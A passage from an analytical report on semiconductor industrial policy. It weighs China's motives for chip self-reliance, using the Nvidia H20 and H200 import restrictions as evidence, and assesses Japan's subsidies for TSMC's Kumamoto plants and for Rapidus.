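*Made in China 2025*, which the State Council published in 2015, covered ten industries, including information technology. It set a goal that China should make 40% of its core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The 70% target applies to components and materials in general, though commentators often quote it as a target for chips alone.

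As early as 2006, China was pursuing self-reliance largely for efficiency, through a plan for "indigenous innovation". According to Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, the plan grew out of commercial frustration. China had been offering foreign firms access to its market in return for technology, and officials thought this exchange was no longer working. Disputes over patents and standards convinced them that China needed to own more of the technology itself to grow as fast as it could.

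Security motives appeared next, also before the ZTE ban. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* dates the policy of targeting supply-chain chokepoints to 2014. Schindowski and colleagues describe a 2016 national innovation strategy that warned of foreign-controlled chokepoints and devoted a chapter to **military-civil fusion**, the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces.

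By 2016, China had put in writing its desire for market share, its fear of chokepoints and the military link. American policy had some influence on these motives, since Western governments had limited military-related sales to China for decades, and in 2015 Washington refused to let Intel supply processors for Chinese supercomputers. But the broad restrictions on Chinese companies came later, so they can explain why Beijing has pursued its goals harder, but not why it has them.

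DiPippo and colleagues think the ZTE ban and the restrictions on Huawei made China's long-standing goal of chip self-reliance urgent. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips and a few other technologies in which China still trails. In April 2026 the State Council issued a supply-chain security regulation that lets officials investigate threats to Chinese supply and take countermeasures.

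*Made in China 2025* had uneven results. Rhodium Group finds that China cut its import dependence and built strong exporters in electric vehicles and communications equipment, but not in high-end chips. The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned that work. Its members compete with Chinese firms, which gave it some interest in describing a formidable rival, so the finding that China fell short in high-end chips is more convincing.

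### RAND's finding: from growth towards security

DiPippo and colleagues conclude that under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, policy has moved from growth and catching up towards national security, self-reliance and leadership at the technological frontier. Part of their evidence comes from peer-reviewed articles from 2015 to 2025 in China's largest academic database, limited to those with a minimum number of downloads. They chose two official phrases to represent each of 13 goals and ranked the goals by how much the use of those phrases had grown. Self-reliance came first and technology leadership second. Productivity growth came ninth, global competitiveness twelfth, and employment and wages last.

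The ranking measures how much a phrase's use has changed rather than how important the phrase is. A phrase that goes from 10 uses to 500 has grown fiftyfold, but it is still only a quarter as common as one that has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. "Self-reliance and self-strengthening" became a leading slogan only around 2020, so its growth is measured from a low base. Chinese scholars also tend to write about whatever the leadership is talking about. DiPippo and colleagues accept that their analysis shows what is prominent in academic writing on policy and does not track spending.

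The second-placed goal, "technology leadership", is also hard to interpret because one of the two phrases that stand for it means "key core technologies". Schindowski and colleagues explain that officials use this term for complex, strategically important technologies, including those that rivals control and China cannot replace. Work on chokepoints therefore counts towards leadership, much as it counted as innovation in Fang and colleagues' data, so the ranking is weak evidence of a growing primacy motive.

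The five-year plans are better evidence. The 2016–2020 plan covered innovation and becoming a manufacturing powerhouse, and the 2021–2025 plan made technological self-reliance central. But the newest plan lists a "modernized industrial system" ahead of self-reliance. DiPippo and colleagues take this order to mean that technology is supposed to serve industry, and that leaders want economic results from years of research spending now that growth is slower. Security has become more important without replacing the economic aims, which fits Martín Espejo's finding that competitiveness remained China's most common stated motive while security gained.

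### Autonomy and productivity together

Xu, McElroy and colleagues at S&P Global, a ratings and data company, describe Chinese policy as a "dual mandate" to pursue both autonomy and productivity. By autonomy they mean less exposure to foreign suppliers, and they state that the aim is not autarky.

In this account, the balance between security hedging and efficiency depends on the industry. Where China still relies on foreign technology, as in AI processors, the state spends freely and tolerates waste. It is cutting subsidies and pushing weak firms to merge or close in industries where Chinese firms are already strong, such as solar panels and electric vehicles.

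The "AI-plus" plan of August 2025 combines efficiency and security aims. It promotes AI in six areas of the economy and sets a target of 70% adoption of smart devices by 2027. Xu and colleagues expect the fastest adoption in manufacturing, health care, education and consumer services, which suggests that the government wants to raise productivity. The plan also calls for breakthroughs in advanced chips so that Chinese models can run on Chinese hardware.

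Almost any policy fits the dual-mandate reading, so knowing that Beijing wants both autonomy and productivity is not enough to predict whether it will subsidise a chip plant. A subsidy would serve autonomy, while refusing one would serve productivity. The reading becomes useful when the two aims conflict and officials have to choose, as they did when Nvidia's chips came back on sale.

### Evidence from conduct

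The efficiency motive is clearest in China's investment in mature chips. TrendForce forecast in 2023 that China's share of world capacity in mature processes would rise from 29% that year to 33% in 2027. Many of the Chinese plants using these processes sell ordinary chips for cars, appliances and factory equipment, and their owners compete on price. A country investing only for security would also want mature chips, but it would not need to win customers abroad.

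Local competition, rather than national strategy, explains some of China's chip plant construction. Local officials back plants in the hope of promotion, jobs and tax revenue. In Wuhan, a district government backed HSMC, a company that planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chipmaking. The project ran out of money and closed in 2021 without starting production. DiPippo and colleagues report that the new five-year plan includes common rules for procurement and competition across provinces, meant to curb duplicate projects.

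China's hedging is clearest in its policy on chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, but relaxed the rule for advanced production lines where no adequate Chinese tool existed. This fits hedging better than a pursuit of autarky or low cost alone, because the government set a quota but did not make chipmakers wait for Chinese tools.

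Chinese fabs have also bought many foreign tools. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China, including at foreign-owned plants, reached about $50 billion in 2024, more than two-fifths of the world total, according to the trade body SEMI. Some of this was ordinary expansion and some was probably buying ahead of further controls, but the figures don't separate the two.

The strongest evidence for the primacy motive is the link between industry and the armed forces. DiPippo and colleagues regard military-civil fusion as a direct tie between industrial upgrading and military modernisation, and they quote Xi's description of rivalry between states as a competition between systems. China has also made other countries more dependent on its exports. Rhodium Group counts 315 products for which China supplied more than half of world exports in 2024, up from 192 in 2021, and describes laws that raise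 the cost of moving supply chains elsewhere.

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University, examined public procurement records of the Chinese armed forces from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it identified. That dependence is reason enough to want a domestic supply. However, the records are a small, unclassified sample, and while they establish that the Chinese military uses AI chips, they do not show what its leaders hope to achieve with them.

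### What China can make

Estimates of China's self-sufficiency in chips differ partly because analysts define it differently. The research firm IC Insights estimated that plants in China made 16.7%, by value, of the chips that China used in 2021. Chinese-owned companies made only 6.6%, and the rest of that output came from the Chinese plants of foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. A government worried about blocked shipping lanes would count all of this production, but it would exclude the foreign-owned plants if it expected their owners to obey the US government.

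TechInsights estimated that about 23% of the chips used in China in 2023 were made there, far below the 70% target. The share also depends on what counts as Chinese use, because many of the chips go into phones and computers that China exports. DiPippo and colleagues use customs data to show that China was still a net importer of chips in 2025.

SMIC, China's main foundry, has made 7-nanometre-class chips since at least 2023, when one appeared in a Huawei phone. It makes them without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. Its older machines must expose some layers several times, which raises the cost and the chance of error. Xu and colleagues expect AI processors below 7 nanometres to remain difficult for Chinese chipmakers for at least three to five years.

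The cost of each working chip depends heavily on yield, the share of chips produced that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI processors was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, doubling the yield halves the cost of each working chip, and reaching 80% would halve it again. Firms seldom publish yields, and Huawei had reason to let a favorable figure circulate while it was looking for customers.

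The number of AI chips is just as uncertain. The same newspaper report said Huawei planned to make about 400,000 AI processors in 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000. Kessler had a reason to give a low figure, since it suggested that the controls were working. For 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into processors. Huawei's leading model at the time used two dies, so the plan would yield at most 800,000 of those processors, though actual output could differ.

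Chinese chipmakers are not close to meeting domestic demand for AI chips. MERICS, a German research institute on China, judged early in 2026 that Chinese AI chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough, especially for the large companies that build foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products are built). Given this shortage, China should have welcomed a foreign supplier willing to sell.

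### What Beijing told firms about Nvidia chips

Nvidia designed a weakened processor, the H20, to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again in July. Later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September the regulator told China's largest technology firms to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

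One possible reason for this reaction is US Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Hearing this from the seller's government gives a buyer good reason to hedge. But the H20 was a weak chip, and Chinese firms did not lose much by refusing it.

China would give up more by refusing the H200, a far stronger processor. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as having abilities that Chinese chips have yet to match. President Trump approved its sale in December 2025 in return for a 25% payment, and the Commerce Department issued the rule on 13 January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

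Beijing had already begun to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip. On 8 January, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed reports that officials wanted firms to wait. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reported that customs officials had barred the chip and that companies were not to buy it "unless necessary". One source called the restrictions "basically a ban for now".

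It lasted about two weeks. In late January the government conditionally approved the sale of more than 400,000 H200s to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. One source said the conditions were so strict that the companies were not placing orders.

Little then happened for months. In July Chinese officials told leading AI firms that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they specified how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Firms could use the chips to train models, but Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for **inference**, which means running a model after it has been trained. That month Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong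 Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

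Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. If five companies had each received 10,000, about one chip would have entered the mainland for every twelve in storage. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had then stopped shipping. It gave no reason and left further sales out of its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

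The two numbers are hard to reconcile. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported in December 2025, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 H200s. Since hardly any had arrived by mid-July, most of the 600,000 were still unsold, had come by some other route, or did not exist. The stockpile figure deserves some doubt because it comes from anonymous sources, but the direction of Chinese policy is clear from both governments' conduct and Nvidia's accounts.

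### What each motive would have predicted

| Motive | Prediction once Nvidia could sell again | Fit with events |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, on today's prices | Let firms buy whatever does the job at the lowest cost | Poor |
| Efficiency, through learning | Reserve orders for home chipmakers until their costs fall | Fair |
| Security hedge | Import what home firms cannot supply, guarantee them the rest of the market, and perhaps build a stock | Good, apart from the small stock inside the mainland |
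| Autarky | Refuse all foreign chips | Good for mid-January, poor afterwards |
| Primacy | Import as many as possible for the strongest models while building a home supply | Mixed |
| Domestic politics | Protect chipmakers with influence in Beijing | Fair, but hard to test |

The simplest efficiency motive explains China's policy poorly. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, while a large stock of the same chips sat across the border. American controls and smuggling costs account for part of that price, but Beijing could have lowered it by letting the chips in and chose not to.

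Learning by doing is a better economic defence of a closed market, because domestic chipmakers get more orders. This works only if they have spare capacity. If Chinese fabs already sell every AI processor they can make, keeping Nvidia out does not increase their output, and AI firms go short of chips. It can still encourage programmers to write for Chinese hardware and reassure investors that demand will last. This benefit may be considerable, since Nvidia's software is a large part of its appeal, but it would take time to develop, and AI firms would face the shortage immediately.

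The best evidence that China is hedging is that officials allowed foreign chips for training, the task at which Chinese chips do worst, and reserved inference, the easier task, for domestic suppliers. Officials who wanted complete self-sufficiency would not have made an exception for training. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia for training.

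A country hedging against lost access to chips might also have stockpiled H200s while they were on sale. Beijing let few into the mainland, which counts against this kind of hedge. But AI processors lose value within a few years, so they are less suited to stockpiling than gallium or oil. American export rules also treat Hong Kong like the mainland, so chips there have already cleared American controls, and Beijing could admit them at short notice. It is unknown whether anyone planned the Hong Kong stock as a reserve.

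The rule that keeps the chips offshore is harder to interpret. A Chinese company's processors are more exposed to American pressure in another country than at home, so the rule is an odd way to guard against that pressure. It makes more sense if officials feared hidden functions in the hardware or wanted mainland data centres to buy Chinese chips. They did not want firms to lose the offshore chips, since in November 2026 the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington restricted remote access to AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

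A government racing to have the strongest AI in 2026 would have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing's restrictions on the chip slowed its own leading companies, while their American rivals had no such limit. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that Beijing was seeking primacy within a year or two, but weak evidence against the idea that it is seeking primacy by 2035, because a state that wants lasting superiority also needs chips that its rival cannot withhold.

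China's guidance stayed broadly the same across two chips and about sixteen months of changing relations with the United States. Hedging combined with protection for a young industry explains this better than bargaining does. Bargaining could still explain some of the reversals, since refusing a product that the American president wants to sell may improve China's position in trade talks, and letting some in may reward a concession.

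### Leaders, provinces, chipmakers and AI firms

Different groups hold these motives. The central leadership worries most about chokepoints and can make others pay to reduce the risk. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as money became tighter, and that the state relies more on mandates. An order to run models on Chinese chips costs the government almost nothing, but the companies that obey it work more slowly and pay more for electricity. Subsidy totals therefore leave out a growing share of the premium China pays for security.

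Provincial leaders want the industry in their own provinces. Xu and colleagues report that local governments have offered cheap power and favourable contracts to data centres that install Chinese processors, which use more electricity than foreign ones for the same work. Shanghai concentrates on semiconductors and Shenzhen on AI, and any province that builds a factory can describe it as a contribution to national self-reliance. Local governments and their investment companies bear much of the risk, so Beijing learns of failures late.

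Chipmakers gain when officials steer customers away from foreign chips, so they share the leadership's wish for a protected market in what they sell. But they lose when officials steer them away from foreign tools, which is what domestic toolmakers want. The 50% equipment rule exists because fabs would otherwise have bought more equipment abroad.

The large AI companies have the clearest efficiency motive. They compete with one another and with American models, so they want the processor that trains a model fastest, though they say so cautiously. MERICS notes that Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's chip industry association, publicly supported importing advanced chips to relieve the shortage, a surprising position for a representative of the domestic industry. Smaller companies with lighter computing needs have found it easier to accept Chinese processors.

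Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of an Nvidia graphics card that was less powerful than the H200 and still allowed under American rules. These orders suggest that James was wrong to judge in August that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market and that the H200 had therefore arrived too late for Nvidia.

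## Japan: Rapidus and the TSMC plant in Kumamoto

Japan's government has organised two major efforts to strengthen its chip industry, about 45 years apart and for different reasons. In 1976 the trade ministry launched the VLSI Project, named after "very large-scale integration", which means packing ever more transistors onto one chip. NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba developed basic manufacturing techniques together, then competed to sell products. The aim was to make Japanese firms more competitive, and by the mid-1980s they held about half of the world DRAM market (Akabane 2026, *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*).

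Japan did not keep that lead. Under American pressure, it signed an agreement in 1986 that limited how cheaply its firms could sell chips. Korean memory makers expanded, and Japanese companies kept design and manufacturing in the same firm while the rest of the industry moved to foundries. Elpida, the last big Japanese DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it for ¥60 billion. Renesas, which makes logic chips for cars, survived with state help but never got beyond the 40-nanometre process. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) now puts Japan's share of the world chip market below 10%.

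Japan's current push into chips grew out of worry about supply. China suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 after boats collided near disputed islands, and the chip shortage that began in 2020 hit Japanese industry. In May 2022 Japan enacted the Economic Security Promotion Act, which covers stable supplies of critical materials, the safety of infrastructure, support for advanced technology, and secrecy for some patents. METI subsidizes the big chip plants under an amended law on 5G networks that took effect two months earlier, although the Act is often treated as the start of Japan's chip subsidies. The government has budgeted about ¥2.2 trillion for subsidies under the 5G law.

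### Autonomy and indispensability

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed two terms in 2020 that still shape the policy. **Strategic autonomy**, which the party regarded as defensive, is the ability to keep essential parts of the economy running under outside pressure. Akabane stresses that this does not require complete self-sufficiency, so it resembles supply resilience much more than the autarky Japan pursued in the 1930s. **Strategic indispensability**, which the party regarded as offensive, means being a supplier that other countries cannot replace.

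Unlike autarky, indispensability works only if foreigners keep buying. It also differs from efficiency. Japanese carmakers can earn good profits in a market full of substitutes, but this gives Tokyo little leverage. A government that wanted to be indispensable might pay to keep a small, unprofitable step in the supply chain that nobody else could do. Japan already has some positions of this kind. Its firms hold about half of the world market for chip materials, and some of these materials have few other suppliers.

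The idea works as a hedge through deterrence, since a state will hesitate to cut off Japan if Japan can retaliate. But Japan can also use the same position to coerce other states, which makes it a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense and brings the idea close to the primacy motive. Using the leverage also weakens it, as happened when Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019.

### Two bets

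Japan has put most of its money for logic chips into a TSMC plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, and into Rapidus, a new company that is trying to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido.

| | Kumamoto, first plant | Kumamoto, second plant | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support | Up to ¥476 billion | Up to ¥732 billion under the old plan; new sum not settled | About ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026 |
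| Control | TSMC holds over 80%; Sony, Denso and Toyota hold stakes | Same company | Private firms hold most votes; the state has a veto |
| Technology | TSMC | TSMC | IBM licence, ASML machines |
| Chips | 22–28 nm (12–16 nm to be dropped) | 3 nm (originally 6–12 nm) | 2 nm |
| Main customers | Makers of cars, machinery and electronics | Buyers of AI chips | More than 60 prospects, mostly foreign |
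| Production | Since late 2024 | From December 2028 | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 |

### Kumamoto

The first Kumamoto plant is a good example of a security hedge. Its chips are mature by world standards, but they are more advanced than the logic chips Renesas can make. Akabane divides the supply chain into tools and materials, chipmaking, and products that contain chips. In this scheme, the plant gives Japanese toolmakers another customer and Japanese carmakers another supplier, and all three steps are in Japan.

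Critics cited by Akabane complain that the subsidy goes to a foreign company and that TSMC still does the packaging and makes the masks, which carry the circuit pattern, in Taiwan. The complaint about ownership matters less for a hedge, since a blockade of Taiwan would not close a plant in Kyushu. METI also made at least ten years of continuous production a condition of its support, according to its list of approved plants. This protects Japan if TSMC finds it cheaper to move production back to Taiwan once the danger seems past. The list also includes up to ¥713 billion for a memory plant in Hiroshima owned by Micron, an American firm, so TSMC is not the only foreign company Japan supports. The complaint about masks and packaging is more serious, since the same dependence on Taiwan made the Arizona plant a weaker hedge.

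A strong earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, and TSMC stopped production at its plant there to check the equipment, according to CNA's *熊本地震 經長：台積電JASM一廠暫停進行設備檢查* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reports that the plant was running normally again a week later, an excellent result by the "time to recovery" measure. But Toyota and Sony had also halted factories in the region. Although a domestic plant protects its customers against a blockade abroad, a local disaster can stop the plant and its customers at the same time.

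The plan for the second plant has moved away from its original purpose. METI approved the plant in February 2024 to make 6- and 12-nanometre chips. Two years later, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the plant would make 3-nanometre chips instead because of demand for AI. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026) cites Japanese reports that Takaichi called the news "thrilling" and offered financial support. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) adds that TSMC's Japanese business had been suffering from weak demand for car chips.

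On 16 October 2026, METI approved a first stage of 6,000 wafers a month at TSMC's second Kumamoto plant instead of the planned 48,000, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). It also allowed TSMC to drop 12- to 16-nanometre chips from the first plant and cut that plant's capacity from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000. The two plants' combined approved capacity therefore fell by about half, from 103,000 wafers a month to 51,000, and Kumamoto will make no chips between 3 and 22 nanometres. Taiwan's government has cleared a larger 3-nanometre line of 15,000 wafers, as Tseng reported in March, but the line's final size depends on how much Japan pays.

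METI said the cut was necessary to make higher-performance products. A government that cared only about keeping car factories supplied would have resisted this change. The plant is still a hedge, because it gives Japan a source of advanced chips that it lacks, but TSMC chose the new product because it sells. The change also weakens Akabane's contrast between the two projects. Akabane's case for Kumamoto rests on chips that Japanese industry already uses, and few Japanese firms use 3-nanometre chips.

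The Kumamoto project also appeals to local politicians. Chip production in Kyushu has risen 60% during TSMC's expansion, although local companies have won only a limited share of the new spending (Wang, 2026, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*). Private investment has followed. In August 2026, Sony and TSMC announced a joint venture to make image sensors near the existing plant, with Sony investing ¥465 billion and TSMC ¥282 billion (Fukuoka Now, 2026, *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture*).

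### Rapidus

Rapidus began in the summer of 2020, when IBM telephoned Tetsuro Higashi, a former chairman of the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to propose a manufacturing project. IBM had developed a 2-nanometre process but had no large factory to use it in. Higashi and Atsuyoshi Koike, now the company's president, took the idea to METI, which gave them an initial research budget of ¥70 billion. Rapidus has to advance eight process generations, from Japan's 40-nanometre level to 2 nanometres, without having sold chips from the generations in between.

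The state's contribution has grown to many times that first budget. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, put it at ¥2.6 trillion (about $17 billion) in June 2026. The figure agrees with METI's own accounts:

¥1.7 trillion in research contracts to March 2026 + ¥0.63 trillion for the following year + ¥0.25 trillion in shares ≈ ¥2.6 trillion

The government has committed this money, but Rapidus had not spent all of it by June. In October METI disclosed a plan to buy another ¥400 billion of shares by fiscal 2029, which would bring the state's shareholding to ¥650 billion, as reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). So far the ministry has requested only the first ¥150 billion, in its budget for fiscal 2027 (Japanese fiscal years start in April). It is also considering ¥300 billion more for research that year. If all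 of this is approved, the total will reach about ¥3.3 trillion.

Private investors have been more cautious than the government about funding Rapidus, and taxpayers have so far supplied more than nine-tenths of the money. In February 2026, 32 companies and other investors put in ¥167.6 billion. This beat the target of ¥130 billion but is only a sixth of the roughly ¥1 trillion in private equity that Rapidus wants. The company also hopes to borrow more than ¥2 trillion, partly with state guarantees.

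The government normally has just 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus, so that managers can act like those of a private firm. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions that would threaten economic security. If the company is heading for insolvency, commits fraud or loses its top managers for a long time, the state can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones and take control. Rapidus's finance chief says this would give the state at least two-thirds of the votes, while Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) puts the share at up to 60%. The veto fits a security motive because it could stop a sale to an unfriendly buyer, and the crisis powers mostly protect the taxpayers' investment.

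Koike said in early 2026 that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 potential customers, mostly foreign companies working on AI, high-performance computing and robots. By July none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Koike had expected customers to start making announcements late in the year.

In November 2026, Rapidus said it still planned to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Ten days later, Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) described reports that the company had made working transistors but was having trouble combining them into memory cells. Processors contain huge numbers of these cells, so a process that cannot make them reliably is not ready for customers.

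On 3 December the newspaper Nikkei reported that Rapidus would put off full production of chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later. Only its standard 2-nanometre chips, meant for cars and robots, are still due in fiscal 2027. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an executive blamed the delay on customers' growing demands. Rapidus may therefore meet its official target but miss the market most of its prospective customers are in. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips since late 2025.

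### Do the instruments fit the goals?

Wiegand's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Geoeconomic Industrial Policies*, compares the chip policies of Japan and South Korea from January 2020 to July 2025. For each policy, Wiegand records the goal, the state's stated reason for intervening, how narrowly the state targets the policy, and the instrument it uses. Because governments may hide their intentions, Wiegand then checks whether the instrument could plausibly achieve the stated goal and whether the goal makes sense given the country's situation.

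Wiegand sorts the instruments into four types. Inducements reward firms and sanctions restrict them, and either can be "offensive" or "defensive".

| Instrument | Example | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive inducement | Research subsidies | 6 | 19 |
| Defensive inducement | Help to diversify suppliers | 0 | 2 |
| Offensive sanction | Export controls | 0 | 0 |
| Defensive sanction | Import barriers | 1 | 3 |

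Japan and South Korea usually aimed for resilient supply, and usually acted to depend less on foreigners. Both worked with friendly countries rather than seeking autarky. South Korea talked more about national security, but its policy instruments did not always match that goal. It also showed some ambition to gain influence through its chip industry, and Wiegand thinks it probably wants that influence as diplomatic leverage. Japan's policy was more centralised and coherent, which Wiegand attributes to its single central law on economic security.

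Like the larger datasets of stated motives, these counts are a poor measure of the scale of policy. The absence of offensive sanctions should also be interpreted cautiously, because Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, within the period of the study. A study of industrial policy may reasonably leave out such trade measures, but China sees Japan's indispensability most clearly in them. Looking only at the subsidies makes Japan's policy seem more purely defensive than it is.

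Akabane in effect applies the same test to Rapidus, which does badly. The stated goal is a secure supply for Japan, but Japan has almost no industry that uses 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus has opened a sales subsidiary in California, and Akabane expects its main market to be the United States. The company would then add a Japanese step to a supply chain that runs from Dutch machines to American data centres, but would do little to secure the chip supply of Japanese factories.

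### Insurance or revival

The case for Rapidus as insurance is easiest to make over a ten-year horizon. Self-driving cars and factory robots will need advanced processors, and Japan is strong in both industries. If Japan waits until these industries depend on 2-nanometre chips, it will be too late to start, because building a fab and training its engineers take years. The Kumamoto plant cannot fully replace Rapidus as insurance, since it relies on TSMC's engineers and research in Taiwan. Rapidus gets its process from IBM and plans to do its own packaging, for which METI approved ¥117 billion in 2026. It could therefore, in principle, deliver finished chips during a war over Taiwan.

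Some common criticisms also seem weaker if the investment is viewed as insurance. Economists have faulted the government for putting Rapidus in Hokkaido, far from the chip cluster in Kyushu. The distance reduces efficiency, but it also makes it less likely that one disaster like the Kumamoto earthquake would disrupt both sites. Even the delay to AI chips has a benefit, because the products still on schedule are for cars and robots, which Japanese firms make.

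The government's own statements count against security hedging as the motive. Takaichi told parliament in February 2026 that chips were central to "growth investment", in an answer reproduced by METI, and spoke of new industrial clusters in Kumamoto and Hokkaido. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, uses the same language about Rapidus, though both also mention economic security. METI's headline targets are for sales of chips made in Japan, which are to rise from about ¥5 trillion now to ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040. These targets don't measure how quickly Japan could recover from a cut-off in supply. *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), from the chip committee of the electronics industry association JEITA, praises Kumamoto and Rapidus as two stages of one successful policy, but the committee's members are among those the policy supports.

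Rapidus is also an expensive way to buy protection. If the support reaches ¥3.3 trillion, the plant runs for ten years and the yearly chance of a cut-off is 2%, the plant would have to prevent about ¥16.5 trillion of losses in a cut-off to break even under the simple insurance calculation. Preventing losses that large seems unlikely while so few Japanese products contain its chips. Japan could instead pay TSMC to enlarge the 3-nanometre line in Kumamoto, which would carry much less technical risk. Rapidus plans to compete on speed in small batches rather than on volume, but a small producer gains manufacturing experience slowly, so its costs may never fall to TSMC's level.

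At least for now, the case for Rapidus cannot rest on making Japan indispensable. Customers short of 2-nanometre capacity may welcome another supplier, but they could replace Rapidus with TSMC or Samsung, so Japan would gain little leverage over them. Japan's chipmaking materials and tools give it far more leverage, at much lower cost to the state.

On present evidence, Rapidus looks mainly like an attempt to revive an industry, with some insurance as a by-product. Large orders from Japanese car and robot makers would strongly support the insurance view, as would contracts giving Japanese buyers priority in an emergency or a published estimate of the losses the plant is supposed to prevent. If most of the output goes to American data centres, and the state pays more after every missed deadline without explaining what risk it is covering, the revival view will be right. The government's most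 revealing choice may come when TSMC asks for money to expand in Kumamoto. A government seeking insurance would compare TSMC's proposal with Rapidus's, while one set on a national champion would hold TSMC back to leave room for Rapidus.

Neither project offers much evidence of a primacy motive. Both depend on foreign technology and goodwill, and officials say little about military uses when justifying them. Takaichi has told ministers to consider defence procurement as a source of demand, but that instruction covers all 17 of the government's strategic industries, so it is weak evidence about the motives for investing in chips.

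### AI models and compute

Japan's support for AI leans further towards efficiency. Its main programme for building models is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, through which METI helps developers pay for compute. In the first round, from February to August 2024, METI subsidised the use of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to build basic skills, and more than 300 people gained experience of developing models. Later rounds put more weight on practical uses and let firms choose any compute provider.

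The programme makes sense as a cheap and quick way to catch up, but it falls well short of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can control and keep using without another state's permission. A government worried mainly about losing access to foreign AI would not have started with two American cloud services. If the United States restricted these services, Japanese engineers would keep what they had learned but would need other computers to apply it.

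The government's newer plans, which METI set out in April 2026, concentrate on "physical AI", which runs robots, vehicles and factory equipment. Officials think competition is shifting from the size of models to combining them with workplace data and know-how, where Japan has an advantage. Japan's shrinking population also gives it an economic reason to automate. The plans are meant to raise productivity and exports, and do not include building the world's most powerful model.

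The same plans are meant to create domestic demand for advanced chips. If they succeed, Japan will need the insurance that Rapidus is supposed to provide even more. The government would then have helped create the dependence that justifies its subsidy, although Japan might still be better off with useful robots that rely on a fragile chip supply than without the robots.

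## The European Union: two Chips Acts and the AI gigafactories

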